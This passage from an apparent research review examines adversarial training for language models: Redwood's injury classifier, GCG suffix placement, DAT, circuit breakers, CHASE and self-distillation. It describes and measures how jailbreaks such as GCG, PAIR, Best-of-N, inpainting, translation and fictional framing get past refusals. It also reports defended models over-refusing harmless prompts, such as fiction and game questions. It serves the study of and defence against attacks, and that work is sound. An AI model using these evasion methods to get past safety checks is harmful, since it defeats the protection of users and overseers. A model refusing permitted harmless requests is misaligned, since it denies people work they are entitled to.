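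Ziegler and colleagues also ran every classifier on the rewrites that contractors had aimed at the other three. Later classifiers blocked more of the rewrites aimed at earlier ones, and the final classifier blocked most of them. Rewrites that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. So adversarial training removed old weaknesses without creating many new ones. This wasn't guaranteed, since a model can easily learn to overreact to one attack and get worse at catching another.

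This pattern fits general intent and patchwork heuristics equally well. A classifier with an improving idea of injury would fail on fewer and fewer of the same snippets. If each round instead added a local rule that blocked some attacks and affected nothing else, the remaining failures would also be ones that earlier classifiers shared.

One researcher rated how blatant the injury was in ten successful rewrites per classifier, without knowing which classifier each had fooled. The later classifiers' failures tended to be milder. The worst of the ten against the baseline had a character losing his only remaining hand, while the worst against the final classifier implied that a character's father had died before the scene. This is weak evidence of progress towards recognising injury in general, because one person rated only ten snippets per classifier. The trend also reflects which rewrites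 the contractors chose to try. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they produced more blatant failures than the contractors had, partly because they used different tactics. A classifier that had learned a general rule should have held up better against those tactics.

### The team's second look

After the paper came out, a member of the team set out to construct an egregious failure and did so in about 40 minutes. The prompt is a tender conversation about walking in a garden. In the completion, a character's eyes explode and he dies on the spot after snapping out a line of near-nonsense about patrol vehicles and watercraft. The classifier gave this a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough to pass at the thresholds the team had chosen. The nonsense came from repeatedly swapping words for whichever replacement lowered the score most. It resembles the gibberish that GCG appends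 to a prompt, except that a person picked the words with help from a program.

The classifier did worse on a broader check. The team tested it on the validation rewrites, which are tool-assisted rewrites kept out of training. They used a threshold of 50%, so a snippet was labeled injurious only if the classifier's estimated probability of injury was above 50%. The classifier labeled more than 99% of the rewrites harmless, although people had marked about two thirds of the rewrites as injurious.

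The team attributes the poor result on validation rewrites to the network being too small to learn much from some 6,000 injurious attack snippets. But the result shows only that whatever the classifier learned didn't carry over to new rewrites. It might have done better on the rewrites it had trained on.

The researchers also came to suspect that much of the measured gain was attack recognition, which needn't have made the classifier any better at spotting injuries elsewhere. They had two reasons for blaming the way they ran the project:

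- Contractors found a few simple tactics and repeated them. Because the team updated the target only once while collecting rewrites, old tactics kept working for a long time and filled the training set.
- Most of the rewrites were borderline. Contractors had instructions to push the score as low as possible while keeping some injury in the text, and the easiest way to do this is to make the injury faint. The classifier therefore saw few blatant injuries in disguise.

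The team argues that with many small rounds, the classifier would soon have blocked anything recognisable as an attack. Contractors would then have had to write snippets that looked like ordinary stories, and the classifier could have caught those only by getting better at recognising injury. The researchers count the project as evidence that robustness is difficult to achieve on a hard task, but because of the project's mistakes, they don't regard it as proof that adversarial training can't produce a robust classifier.

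### Two thresholds, two verdicts

Training can double the time an attack takes even if the classifier still labels almost every such attack harmless, because the two results concern very different thresholds. The invented scores below show how this can happen.

| | Baseline | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Score for a disguised injury | 0.1% | 1% |
| At a threshold of about 0.18% | Accepts | Rejects |
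| At a threshold of 50% | Accepts | Accepts |

Training has made the second classifier's injury score for the edited text ten times as high, which is enough to stop the current attack. An attacker now has to spend time finding further edits to bring the score back down. But the classifier still gives a probability of only about 1% that someone was hurt.

At its operating threshold, the final classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets. To stop a rewrite, it therefore only had to score the rewrite higher than about three quarters of harmless snippets. Detecting that the sentence was slightly unusual would often be enough, even if the classifier didn't detect the injury.

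The training labels would have encouraged the classifier to treat signs of doctoring as evidence of injury, whatever happened in the story. In the training data, 10% of ordinary snippets were injurious, compared with 21% of paraphrases and 62% of tool-assisted rewrites. If the classifier had become more likely to flag doctored text in general, that would explain why later classifiers in the cross-test blocked rewrites aimed at earlier ones but did no better on ordinary stories.

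However, the result at the 50% threshold also limits how well the classifier can have recognised attacks. If it had learned only to identify rewrites, but did so perfectly, it should have scored each one at 62% or higher, the share of injuries among the rewrites it trained on. Almost none scored above 50%. So the classifier had not learned to identify the disguised injuries, or to recognise the disguise reliably. At most, it had learned to score rewrites slightly higher, by enough to matter at a threshold of one in 500.

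The team had suspicions about whether adversarial training raised scores in response to the disguise or the injury, but didn't measure this. A direct test would have contractors rewrite harmless snippets with the same tool while keeping them harmless. If adversarial training had raised the scores of those snippets too, the better explanation would be that the classifier had learned to recognize attacks.

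### Failures of understanding and failures of intent

A more basic problem with the task was that a classifier can pass an injurious sentence simply because it doesn't understand what the sentence describes. This is a capability failure, and even a model that did its best to follow its overseers' wishes would sometimes fail this way. Redwood had set out to learn about intent failures, in which the model understands the situation well enough to behave correctly but does something else. Ziegler and colleagues expected accidental mistakes to become less common as AI systems improve, and deliberate misbehaviour to become more dangerous.

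Most of the classifier's failures were probably of the first kind. To see the injury in "Not like Alex", a reader has to connect it with the previous speaker's fear of dying forgotten and infer that Alex did die. A small network may be unable to do that. Such a failure is weak evidence about which rule the network learned. Similarly, in the earlier example, we can't tell much about whether the classifier has a general rule against injury, because it doesn't know what bullets do.

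The cause of the exploding-eyes failure is less clear. The classifier caught all but two of 2,447 injuries in ordinary stories, so it had presumably learned, at least roughly, that a man who dies on the spot has been injured. The text around the injury still lowered the score. That looks more like a reliance on surface features than missing knowledge, although "knowledge" may be the wrong word if adding a line about watercraft can make the classifier miss a death. A reader of the team's follow-up tried the passage on GPT-3, which failed when he asked it directly whether there was an injury but usually succeeded when he had it check the text sentence by sentence. The team replied that this was unsurprising because the attack had targeted a different model.

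The GPT-3 result shows why it is hard to say what a model understands, since the answer depended on how the question was asked. Ziegler and colleagues admit that they have no good definition of understanding but suggest two practical tests. One is to let a language model continue the story after the disputed sentence and see whether the continuation treats the character as hurt. The other is to measure how much extra training a model needs before it can do a task that depends on the missing knowledge. If it needs hardly any, it probably had the knowledge already.

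A larger network should make fewer mistakes of understanding. Ziegler and colleagues expected it to do substantially better but still have the same problem, because even the best models of the time failed to understand many things that people do. The team preferred to change the task so that failure would require skill. They would count only vividly described injuries and train the story-writing model itself instead of a filter. A model too weak to describe an injury vividly would then almost never fail, and one that could describe it should also be able to learn not to. Ziegler told Filan that he also wished they had used a strict definition of injury for testing and a wider one for training, which would have given the system a margin of safety.

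Even the improved task would do little to remove proxies that give the right label on the inputs contractors can produce, because contractors could only find failures that people could write and label.

### Two controlled studies of human-written attacks

Redwood blamed the small number of rounds for much of its disappointment. Two earlier experiments, on simpler language tasks unrelated to safety, are relevant to whether more rounds would have helped. Both compared ordinary human-written data with data that people wrote to fool a model.

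Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested a single round. They showed paid workers the openings of Wikipedia articles and asked for five questions about each, with answers that appear in the text. They randomly assigned each worker to one of three groups. One group earned a bonus for each question that fooled the language model BERT, another earned a bonus for each question that fooled ELECTRA, and the third saw no model. Because the assignment was random, differences between the groups' questions must come from the attempt to fool a model, not from differences between the workers. The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of adversarial and ordinary questions about the same passages.

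Training on adversarial questions helped models answer other adversarial questions. On a collection that earlier researchers had built by attacking a model called RoBERTa, a RoBERTa network got 21.9% of answers exactly right after training on questions that had fooled BERT, and 12.8% after training on ordinary ones. The advantage mostly reversed on more varied material. When Kaushik and colleagues tested BERT on twelve outside datasets, training on ordinary questions gave significantly better results than training on adversarial ones on nine of them, and the gap was more than ten percentage points on six. On biomedical questions, for example, BERT scored 35.1% after ordinary training and 23.5% after training on the questions that had fooled it. One of the exceptions was DROP, which was also built adversarially.

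This could happen because workers who tried to fool BERT asked for more numerical reasoning and fewer dates and names, apparently because they noticed what BERT was good at, so a model trained on their questions learns from a lopsided sample. Models usually did better when trained on a random selection of the workers' attempts, including failed ones, than when trained only on the successful attacks. Mixing adversarial questions with a larger number of ordinary ones reduced the disadvantage, which may be why Redwood's classifier, whose training set was 89% ordinary snippets, didn't get worse on ordinary stories.

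In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) collected training data over 20 rounds. The model had to decide whether a statement follows from a passage. To let it improve quickly, the researchers used only ten passages, from old books on subjects such as sound and yellow fever. Workers wrote 550 statements per round under each of three conditions: with no model to attack, against a model that never changed, and against a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Other workers checked the labels. The researchers and five invited experts wrote about a thousand test statements on the same passages, with no model to attack.

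For the first four rounds, ordinary data gave the best results. Then its benefits levelled off and the adversarial data overtook it. After 20 rounds, the model trained on attacks against a continually updated target made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. Its accuracy was 84.4%, which implies about 79% for the model trained on ordinary data, while people averaged 93.2%. Training on attacks against an unchanging target gave a smaller improvement.

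The later attacks were more varied and grammatically more complex, and they offered fewer shortcuts. Wallace and colleagues measured one shortcut by training a network on the statements alone. Without the passages, it should have done no better than guessing, but it got 75.4% right on the ordinary data because the workers' wording often revealed the answer. On attacks against the updated model, it got 69.7%. The general-intent account relies on attacks removing shortcuts in this way, but the process was slow and left much of this shortcut in place.

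These findings partly support Redwood's diagnosis. Redwood used three kinds of attack and changed the target only a few times, so its project was closer to the stage where Wallace and colleagues saw no advantage than to the stage where they saw one. The gain also extended to statements that nobody had written as attacks, so it didn't come only from recognizing attacks.

But it took around 700 statements per passage, and it didn't extend to new material. When Wallace and colleagues tested their models on two existing datasets with different passages, all three did about as well as the model they had started from. Redwood's filter had to handle any story, with fewer than 19,000 attack snippets to learn from. More rounds with the same number of snippets might have beaten the contractors' favourite tactics, but Wallace and colleagues' result gives little reason to expect that the filter would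 have learned a rule that works on stories unlike those the contractors had attacked.

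## Tests with attacks that were left out of training

Redwood tested its classifier on the same kinds of attack it had used in training. A deployed model also faces attacks that its developers didn't anticipate, so other researchers have changed the attack between training and test. If a model fails on an attack that a red team could easily have produced, that is evidence for patchwork heuristics over both other accounts. Some of these experiments only move a string to another part of the text, while others replace the whole method of attack.

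### Moving the attack string

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) turned language models into classifiers that decided, for example, whether an email was spam or a film review was positive. They adversarially trained Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion. They also tested a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters but did not adversarially train it.

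Howe and colleagues' main attack was GCG, which added ten tokens to the end of each text. A spam email is still spam with gibberish added to the end, so a program could generate and label the attacks without human help. Redwood could not do this with stories. Howe and colleagues also counted an attack as successful only if the model had classified the text correctly without it. This excludes the clearest failures of understanding, which had made Redwood's results hard to interpret.

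In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 new attacked texts to a pool, and trained on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. They favoured recent attacks and those that still fooled the model, and they lengthened the attack's search as training went on. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size, and accuracy on ordinary texts usually held steady or improved.

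Howe and colleagues then changed the attack.

| Attack in training | Attack in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, up to 64 search steps | GCG, 128 search steps | Robustness carries over at every size |
| GCG | BEAST, a weaker attack that also appends a string | Robustness carries over at every size |
| Random strings | GCG | Success rate falls from above 95% to below 75% for small models, and by less for large ones |
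| GCG string at the end | GCG string 90% of the way through the text | Large models keep most of their robustness, while small ones improve slowly or stop improving |
| GCG string at the end | GCG string at the front | No size transfers well |

The last two results appear as curves, without exact rates. The test with the string at the front was run only once per model because it takes much more computation.

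A classifier that had learned to judge the email and ignore stray gibberish should have resisted the string wherever it appeared. A red team could easily have put the string at the front, so the failure there counts against both general intent and the reachable-distribution proxy. The classifier seems more likely to have learned a local rule, such as giving little weight to whatever comes last. That rule would help somewhat when the string is near the end, but not at all when it comes first.

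However, a string at the front may simply be a stronger attack. These models process each token using only that token and the ones before it, so a string at the front can affect how the model processes every word of the email, while a string at the end can't affect any of them. A classifier with a fairly general rule might therefore still fail against this attack. Training a model on strings at the front would be one way to find out. If it soon became robust to them, the strength of the attack probably wasn't the main obstacle.

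Larger models generalised further, although the advantage depended on the task. Even the smallest Qwen model stayed robust when classifying spam with the string moved inside the text, but not on the harder task of choosing the more harmless of two conversations. Howe and colleagues suggest that transfer to new attacks improves gradually with size, and that moving the string to the front was too large a change for any model they trained. Their largest model had 11.6 billion parameters, so the result doesn't rule out transfer in a much larger one.

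The result for random strings may reflect how small models learn to recognize attacks. Howe and colleagues suspect that these models use simple heuristics, so a few examples with unexpected endings are enough to help them. But GCG had succeeded against the small models nearly every time, which left more room for an easy improvement, and the researchers did not look inside the models to check whether they use such heuristics.

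They also estimated how much computation an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time. For a model of a given size, doubling the computation used for adversarial training less than doubled the computation the attacker needed. The increase was even smaller when the test attack differed from the training attack.

All these attacks insert a short string and leave the rest of the text unchanged. An earlier post on the project, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), described this as a simple threat model and left rephrased prompts, which chat models face all the time, to future work.

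### Prompts from a diffusion model

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced R2D2, an early adversarial training method for chat models that trains a model against GCG suffixes. Mazeika and colleagues also compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences, and found that no defence worked against every attack. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) states that R2D2's developers tested it only on GCG. This seems too harsh, since Mazeika and colleagues claim that R2D2 improved robustness across a wide range of attacks, although their claim to the best results of the time is about GCG, the attack used in training.

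Hu and colleagues developed distributional adversarial training (DAT) to address the ordinary rewordings that a training set of suffixes leaves out. They use LLaDA, a diffusion language model, to generate 1,000 prompts for each harmful answer in an existing dataset. They test these prompts on the model they want to defend and keep the 16 that draw the most harmful answers. They then train the model on the selected prompts while an optimiser perturbs the prompts' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the network.

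The perturbation doesn't have to correspond to any text a person could type. Writing $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the harmful answer, $y_{\text{ref}}$ for a refusal and $\delta$ for the perturbation, the adversary looks for the $\delta$ that maximises

$$\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{ref}}\mid x+\delta),$$

and training changes the parameters $\theta$ to reduce that maximum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives the refusal a probability of 50% and the harmful answer 10%. The expression is then $\ln(0.1/0.5)$, or about −1.6. If a perturbation swaps the two probabilities, the expression rises to +1.6, and training pushes it back down. A further term penalises the model for changing its answers to ordinary prompts.

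Hu and colleagues tested each part of the method separately on Llama-3-8B. The table gives the percentage of 100 harmful behaviours that each attack elicited. The inpainting attack uses prompts from the diffusion model. The last column also counts repeated sampling of the plain request.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
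| Perturbations only | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 |
| Both (DAT) | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 |
| MixAT, in a version with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 |

DAT does much better overall than the alternatives, but almost all of its advantage comes from inpainting. That attack was not held out for DAT, since the training prompts came from the same kind of generator. The inpainting test still required some generalisation, because its harmful behaviours came from a different collection. On GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N, which were held out, MixAT does about as well as DAT or slightly better. Hu and colleagues motivated DAT with translated and past-tense requests, but their main comparison includes neither.

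Best-of-N and inpainting both broke the undefended model almost every time. As the middle rows show, training on perturbations stopped Best-of-N completely, but inpainting still succeeded 88% of the time. Training on diffusion prompts cut inpainting's success rate to 23% but left Best-of-N's at 88%. An imperfectly learned general rule can't easily explain this reversal, because if one attack were harder to resist, it should have been harder after both kinds of training. Each kind of training seems to have produced its own protection, as the patchwork account predicts.

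The combined training might still have produced a more general protection than its parts produce separately. The table doesn't settle this, since a model with both separate protections would be roughly as robust to the two attacks as DAT is.

The choice of training prompts mattered too. Inpainting succeeded 54% of the time after training on one effective prompt per behaviour, and 22% after training on sixteen. When Hu and colleagues trained on the sixteen least effective prompts out of each thousand, inpainting succeeded 61% of the time. Those prompts mostly failed to get the harmful answer even from the undefended model, so there was probably little for training to correct. This supports using varied prompts that work, at least against inpainting.

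### Several defences under one test

Attack success rates from different papers are hard to compare. Mazeika and colleagues found that, under the crude grading that earlier papers used, just changing how many tokens the model may write could change a measured success rate by up to 30%. Akhondzadeh and colleagues therefore ran publicly released versions of several defences through one test setup. These included DAT; latent adversarial training, which perturbs activations deeper in the network than the embeddings; and circuit breakers, a related method that trains a model to redirect its internal representations of harmful content towards refusal. The table shows the percentage of 100 behaviours for which an attack succeeded on Llama-3-8B.

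| Defence | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Plain request, sampled repeatedly | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 70 | 100 | 37 | 99 | 100 |
| DAT | 2 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 47 |
| Latent adversarial training | 11 | 56 | 0 | 4 | 92 | 96 |
| Circuit breakers | 0 | 48 | 59 | 14 | 92 | 98 |

GCG and Best-of-N rarely succeeded against latent adversarial training, but Inpainting, whose prompts read more like ordinary language, succeeded on 92% of behaviours. A developer who tested only with the first two attacks would therefore have greatly overestimated the defence. All three defences failed mainly against particular attacks. For example, PAIR and GCG succeeded at fairly similar rates against the undefended model, but PAIR did far better than GCG against every defended model.

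PAIR's results also depend heavily on how the attack is run. Hu and colleagues had measured a success rate of 8% for PAIR against DAT, compared with 38% here. Their version was weaker in general, breaking 30% of behaviours on the undefended model instead of 70%. Inpainting, however, succeeded more often in their test (32%) than in this one (15%). On Qwen2.5-14B with DAT, at least one attack succeeded for 18% of behaviours in the original test and 44% in the later one. The large gap between DAT and the other two defences appears in both tests, but the exact rates mean little without the details of the search.

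DAT's failures seem to depend heavily on the combination of request and disguise. PAIR succeeded on 38 of the 100 behaviours, inpainting on 15 and GCG on 2, and at least one attack succeeded on 47. If success with one attack were unrelated to success with another, the expected total would be about 48. If the model had failed because it didn't recognise certain requests as harmful, every attack should have succeeded on the same requests, and the total would be closer to 38. The calculation is rough, because luck in each attack's search would also spread the failures across more requests.

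Akhondzadeh and colleagues' own model did much better, with 8% of behaviours broken by at least one attack. However, they trained it on GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N and inpainting, as well as repeated samples of the plain request. Only the harmful behaviours in the test were new, so the result isn't evidence of transfer to new attacks. They also had an interest in the comparison because they developed one of the competing methods, and they acknowledge that their overall advantage depends on how PAIR was set up.

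### An attacker without templates

Markasserithodi and colleagues tried to get broader protection by changing how the attacker learns. They suspected that defences transfer poorly because developers train them on a few fixed kinds of attack. In their method, CHASE, a language model learns to attack by trial and error, without seeing any examples of jailbreaks. The researchers instruct it to rewrite a harmful request while preserving the intent, but don't tell it how to get past a refusal.

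The attacker was a version of the Hermes 4 model with 14 billion parameters, and the defender was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained both with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several outputs for the same prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The attacker's reward was

$$R=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c}{2}\times I.$$

Here $r$ is 1 if the defender refuses and 0 otherwise, $s$ and $c$ measure how specific and how convincing its answer is, and $I$ measures how well the answer fulfils the original request. All the scores run from 0 to 1.

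Multiplying by the intent score $I$ stops the attacker from getting a high reward by changing the subject. Suppose the attacker turns a request for burglary advice into a question about the history of locks, and the defender gives an excellent answer. If answer quality scores 0.9 and intent scores 0.1, the reward is 0.09. Averaging the two scores would have given this harmless exchange a reward of 0.5.

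The researchers collected about 800 rewrites that the defender had answered and trained it to refuse them, in two stages. In the first, the defender generated different answers and received a reward of at least 0.55 for any refusal and nothing for complying. This raised its refusal rate on the rewrites from 0% to 48%. In the second, the researchers sampled many answers from the partly trained defender and trained it to produce the best refusals reliably. If it never refused a prompt, another language model wrote the refusal. This stage also included harmless requests with helpful answers, to discourage the defender from refusing everything.

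The defender was tested on 200 harmful requests from the BeaverTails and JailbreakBench collections. It had not been trained on any of the five attack methods in the test: PAIR, TAP, persuasion prompts, translation, and AutoDAN, which evolves prompts through repeated mutation and selection. The translation attack used Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. An automated judge gave every answer a StrongREJECT score, from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a fully convincing and specific harmful answer.

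As a control, the researchers repeated the two training stages with PAIR-generated prompts in place of the attacker's rewrites. The table averages the scores over the two collections.

| Attack | Undefended | Trained on CHASE rewrites | Trained on PAIR prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Persuasion | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
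| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.34 |

Training on the CHASE rewrites lowered the mean harmfulness score by 43.2%, and training on PAIR prompts, the control, lowered it by 28.6%. The second figure overstates the control's effect on attacks left out of its training, because the mean includes PAIR itself. Over the other four attacks, scores fell by about 51% with the CHASE rewrites and about 9% with the PAIR prompts.

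The control defender, trained on PAIR's prompts, became very good at resisting PAIR but hardly improved against TAP, even though TAP extends PAIR. What it learned was too specific to PAIR's prompts to help against TAP. The CHASE rewrites gave much broader protection with the same defender and training procedure.

Averaged over all ten combinations of attack and collection, the defender's refusal rate rose from 33% to about 52%, which by a rough calculation accounts for two thirds of the 43.2% fall in the score. The rest came from answers that were less specific or convincing. On JailbreakBench requests attacked by PAIR, the refusal rate stayed at 11%, but the score still fell by 20%.

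The defender may have given weaker answers to harmful questions because it had become worse at answering questions in general, not because it was avoiding harm. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10, with the largest losses on tasks that need reasoning.

Training did not generally help against translated requests. On BeaverTails, the score fell slightly, from 0.091 to 0.079. On JailbreakBench, it rose from 0.040 to 0.115, and the defender refused 77% of translated requests, compared with 92% for the original model. Markasserithodi and colleagues call the increase minor and attribute it to a slight weakening of safety across languages during training. The PAIR-trained defender got worse by a similar amount, which suggests that the training procedure was responsible rather than the choice of attacks. The score is still low, but a defender that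 had learned to recognise harmful intent in any form should not have become more likely to comply with harmful requests in Zulu.

Live attacks were also harder to stop than stored ones. In a standard JailbreakBench test with a different automated judge, prompts from earlier PAIR and GCG attacks never succeeded against the defender. When PAIR could see the defender's refusals and revise its prompts, it remained the most effective of the five attacks. The researchers attribute this to training on single rewrites, without any back-and-forth. In the standard test, hand-written jailbreaks that give the model a fixed persona succeeded 27.8% of the time.

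The mean reduction rose to 66.1% after a second round of attack and defence and to 76.0% after a third. PAIR still scored highest, and translation on JailbreakBench stayed well above its starting level. In the later rounds, the attacker got past refusals more often, but the answers it obtained were much less useful. Markasserithodi and colleagues report general conversation scores and refusals of harmless prompts only for the first round, so the effect of the later rounds on these measures is unknown.

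### Attack primitives or a rule about framing

Markasserithodi and colleagues conclude that their attacker found "latent attack primitives", basic ways of framing a request that recur in many attack methods. On this explanation, a defender that learns to recognise the primitives is protected against methods it has never seen. Their control does not rule out a simpler explanation, that any sufficiently diverse set of attacks would have done the same, although they present it as doing so. The control used prompts from a single attack method, so it shows only that one narrow set is not enough. To rule out the simpler explanation, they would need a third defender trained on a mixture of existing attacks about as varied as the CHASE rewrites.

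Reinforcement learning also may not reliably find a wide range of attacks. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft used GRPO to train attackers and defenders in alternation, and found that the attacks tended to become less diverse. Two recent techniques meant to prevent this didn't solve the problem. The researchers warn that the loss of diversity may leave the defender less robust to unfamiliar attacks. The CHASE attacker's attacks also seem to have become less varied, since its developers say it converged on fictional framings.

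Those framings clearly affected the defender. The researchers tested it on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, with 25 prompts in each category.

| Category of harmless prompt | Share answered |
|---|---|
| Privacy of public figures | 96% |
| Definitions | 76% |
| Historical events | 68% |
| Words with a second, harmless meaning | 44% |
| Nonsensical discrimination against a real group | 44% |
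| Real discrimination against an invented group | 40% |
| Harmless targets | 28% |
| Figurative language | 24% |
| Privacy of fictional characters | 16% |
| Harmless contexts, such as games and fiction | 8% |

The defender answered 44.4% of these prompts overall, but only two of the 25 set in games, fiction and similar contexts. It answered all 100 ordinary requests from Alpaca, the collection that also supplied its harmless training examples. A defender that refuses prompts because of their framing would produce these results, since plain requests from a familiar collection lack the features it learned to refuse.

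Markasserithodi and colleagues largely accept this reading, writing in their limitations that the defender "classifies by framing features rather than user intent". Elsewhere they defend the pattern as worth its drawbacks, and cite a survey in which 98% of jailbreaks found in the wild involved some kind of pretence. A developer might reasonably accept that tradeoff for a system that doesn't need to discuss fiction. But the rule still differs from what overseers want, because they don't object to a question about winning a fight in a video game.

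The claim about primitives and the admission about framing are therefore compatible. If many attacks present a harmful request as part of a story, a defender that tends to refuse requests framed as stories will resist many attacks, including some it never trained on. The primitives may be real, but they are features of how attackers disguise requests. A model that learns them is still learning to recognise attacks, though more abstractly than if it memorised PAIR's wording, so this fits the patchwork account.

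But a single rule against fiction can't explain all the results. The defender also refused 99% of the openly harmful prompts in XSTest's contrast set, though most of that ability probably came from the original model, which already refused plain harmful requests. Refusals of persuasion prompts, which need not involve fiction, rose from 26% to 47% on BeaverTails and from 9% to 43% on JailbreakBench. The defender may have learned to recognize several framings, or to detect, less reliably, that a request is disguised. If it had become more likely to refuse every kind of role-play, it should have done better against the hand-written personas.

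The size of the change is also uncertain. Markasserithodi and colleagues give no XSTest scores for the undefended model, so some of the refusals may predate the training. They describe the attacker's training data once as requests from BeaverTails alone and once as including JailbreakBench, so the JailbreakBench requests may not have been entirely new. They tested only one defender model, with 8 billion parameters and one training configuration, and automated judges scored all the answers. Three of the researchers checked the judge of intent against their own ratings of 100 answers and found a correlation of 0.84, but that judge was used mainly to reward the attacker and did not produce the harmfulness scores used in the comparison with PAIR training.

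## Harmless requests, forced openings and the wording of refusals

A model that refused every message would withstand all the attacks described so far. Akhondzadeh and colleagues produced something close to this when they trained Llama-3-8B against attacks for one round without harmless prompts. Afterwards, attacks succeeded on only 1 of 100 harmful behaviours, but the model answered none of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, which are worded to resemble harmful ones. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell only from 63.8% to 63.0%, so a developer who measured only attacks and general knowledge would have missed the refusals.

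When the same round of training included harmless prompts, the model answered 75.6% of the XSTest questions, but attacks still succeeded on 98 behaviours. A control model that learned to reproduce one set refusal for each request showed a similar effect, answering 40.4% of the questions when its training included harmless prompts and 1.2% when it didn't.

Grading answers for harm doesn't reveal needless refusals either. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a harm classifier correctly labels a refusal as safe even when the request was harmless.

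A model can therefore have a low attack success rate whether it learned general intent, learned a patchwork of local rules, or refuses nearly everything. Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran three further tests: they measured the probability a model assigns to different wordings of a refusal, forced it to begin complying, and asked it harmless questions that look harmful. They mainly compared DAT, the method of Hu and colleagues, with their own method, adversarial self-distillation.

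### How self-distillation works

A chat model usually refuses a harmful request when someone asks it plainly, even if a disguised version gets through. Self-distillation uses the model's response to the plain request to correct its response to the disguised one. Each round has these steps:

1. Run GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N, AutoDAN and inpainting against the current model on 100 harmful behaviours, and keep up to 16 successful prompts for each combination of behaviour and attack.
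2. Freeze a copy of the model as the teacher and give it the plain requests. Drop any behaviour for which the teacher complies.
3. Give a disguised prompt to the model in training, the student, and sample four answers.
4. Keep the answers that a grading program scores as harmful.
5. At every token of a harmful answer, move the student's next-token probabilities towards those that the teacher gives after the same partial answer.
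6. Do the same with harmless prompts, which teacher and student both see unchanged, so that the student's ordinary answers stay close to the teacher's.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 with fresh answers, then use the trained student as the starting point and teacher for the next round.

Only the Llama teacher received the extra instruction that the request was harmful.

Step 5 uses the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $p(v)$ is the student's probability for the next token $v$ and $q(v)$ is the teacher's, the penalty is

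$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

Suppose the student has written "Sure," and gives "here" a probability of 90% and "but" 10%, while the teacher gives "here" 10% and "but" 90%. The penalty is $0.9\ln 9-0.1\ln 9$, or about 1.76. If the student moves to 50% for each, the penalty falls to 0.51. The penalty weights each term by the student's probability, so training concentrates on words that the student gives a high probability and the teacher gives a low one.

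Akhondzadeh and colleagues illustrate the signal with a harmful answer about making a violent attack look like self-defence. They replayed the answer through two copies of the same partly trained model, one given the disguised prompt and the other the plain request. At several points, the copy given the plain request favoured words that led back to a refusal. This is only one answer, but it suggests that the disguise kept the model from using a judgement it could already make.

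The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B for five rounds. The number of attack prompts available for training fell from 5,784 at the start to 11 in the last round. The table shows the percentage of 100 new behaviours for which each attack succeeded.

| Qwen2.5-14B | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Plain request, sampled repeatedly | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 91 | 92 | 99 | 29 | 98 | 100 |
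| DAT | 6 | 35 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 44 |
| Self-distillation | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 14 |
| DAT, then self-distillation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Like the Llama model described earlier, the self-distilled model had been trained on most of these attack methods, so the low rates are little evidence of transfer to new ones. Its advantage over DAT also comes mainly from PAIR. In Hu and colleagues' own test, a weaker version of PAIR never succeeded against the DAT-trained Qwen model.

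### One refusal or many

The model's refusals were almost all identical after DAT but varied after self-distillation. Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each of 100 plain harmful requests. The undefended Qwen model wrote 99,699 distinct answers. After DAT, 99.66% of the 100,000 answers were the same, word for word. After self-distillation, the model wrote 99,981 distinct answers.

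Sampling can't show whether the DAT model became more inclined to refuse in general and simply has a favourite phrase, or whether it learned to produce one particular string. To separate these possibilities, the researchers had every model score the same fixed set of texts, without generating anything. For a model $m$, a harmful request $x$ and a candidate answer $c$, the score is

$$s_m(x,c)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_m(c_t\mid x,c_{<t}),$$

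where $c_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token, $c_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $T$ is the answer's length, up to 16 tokens. The test compares this score with the undefended model's score for the same text. The units are nats, and an increase of 0.69 nats makes each token twice as likely on average.

If a model had learned to refuse in general, all kinds of refusal should have become more likely. If it had learned the wording of one specific refusal, that refusal should have become more likely and others less likely. Harmful answers should have become less likely in both cases.

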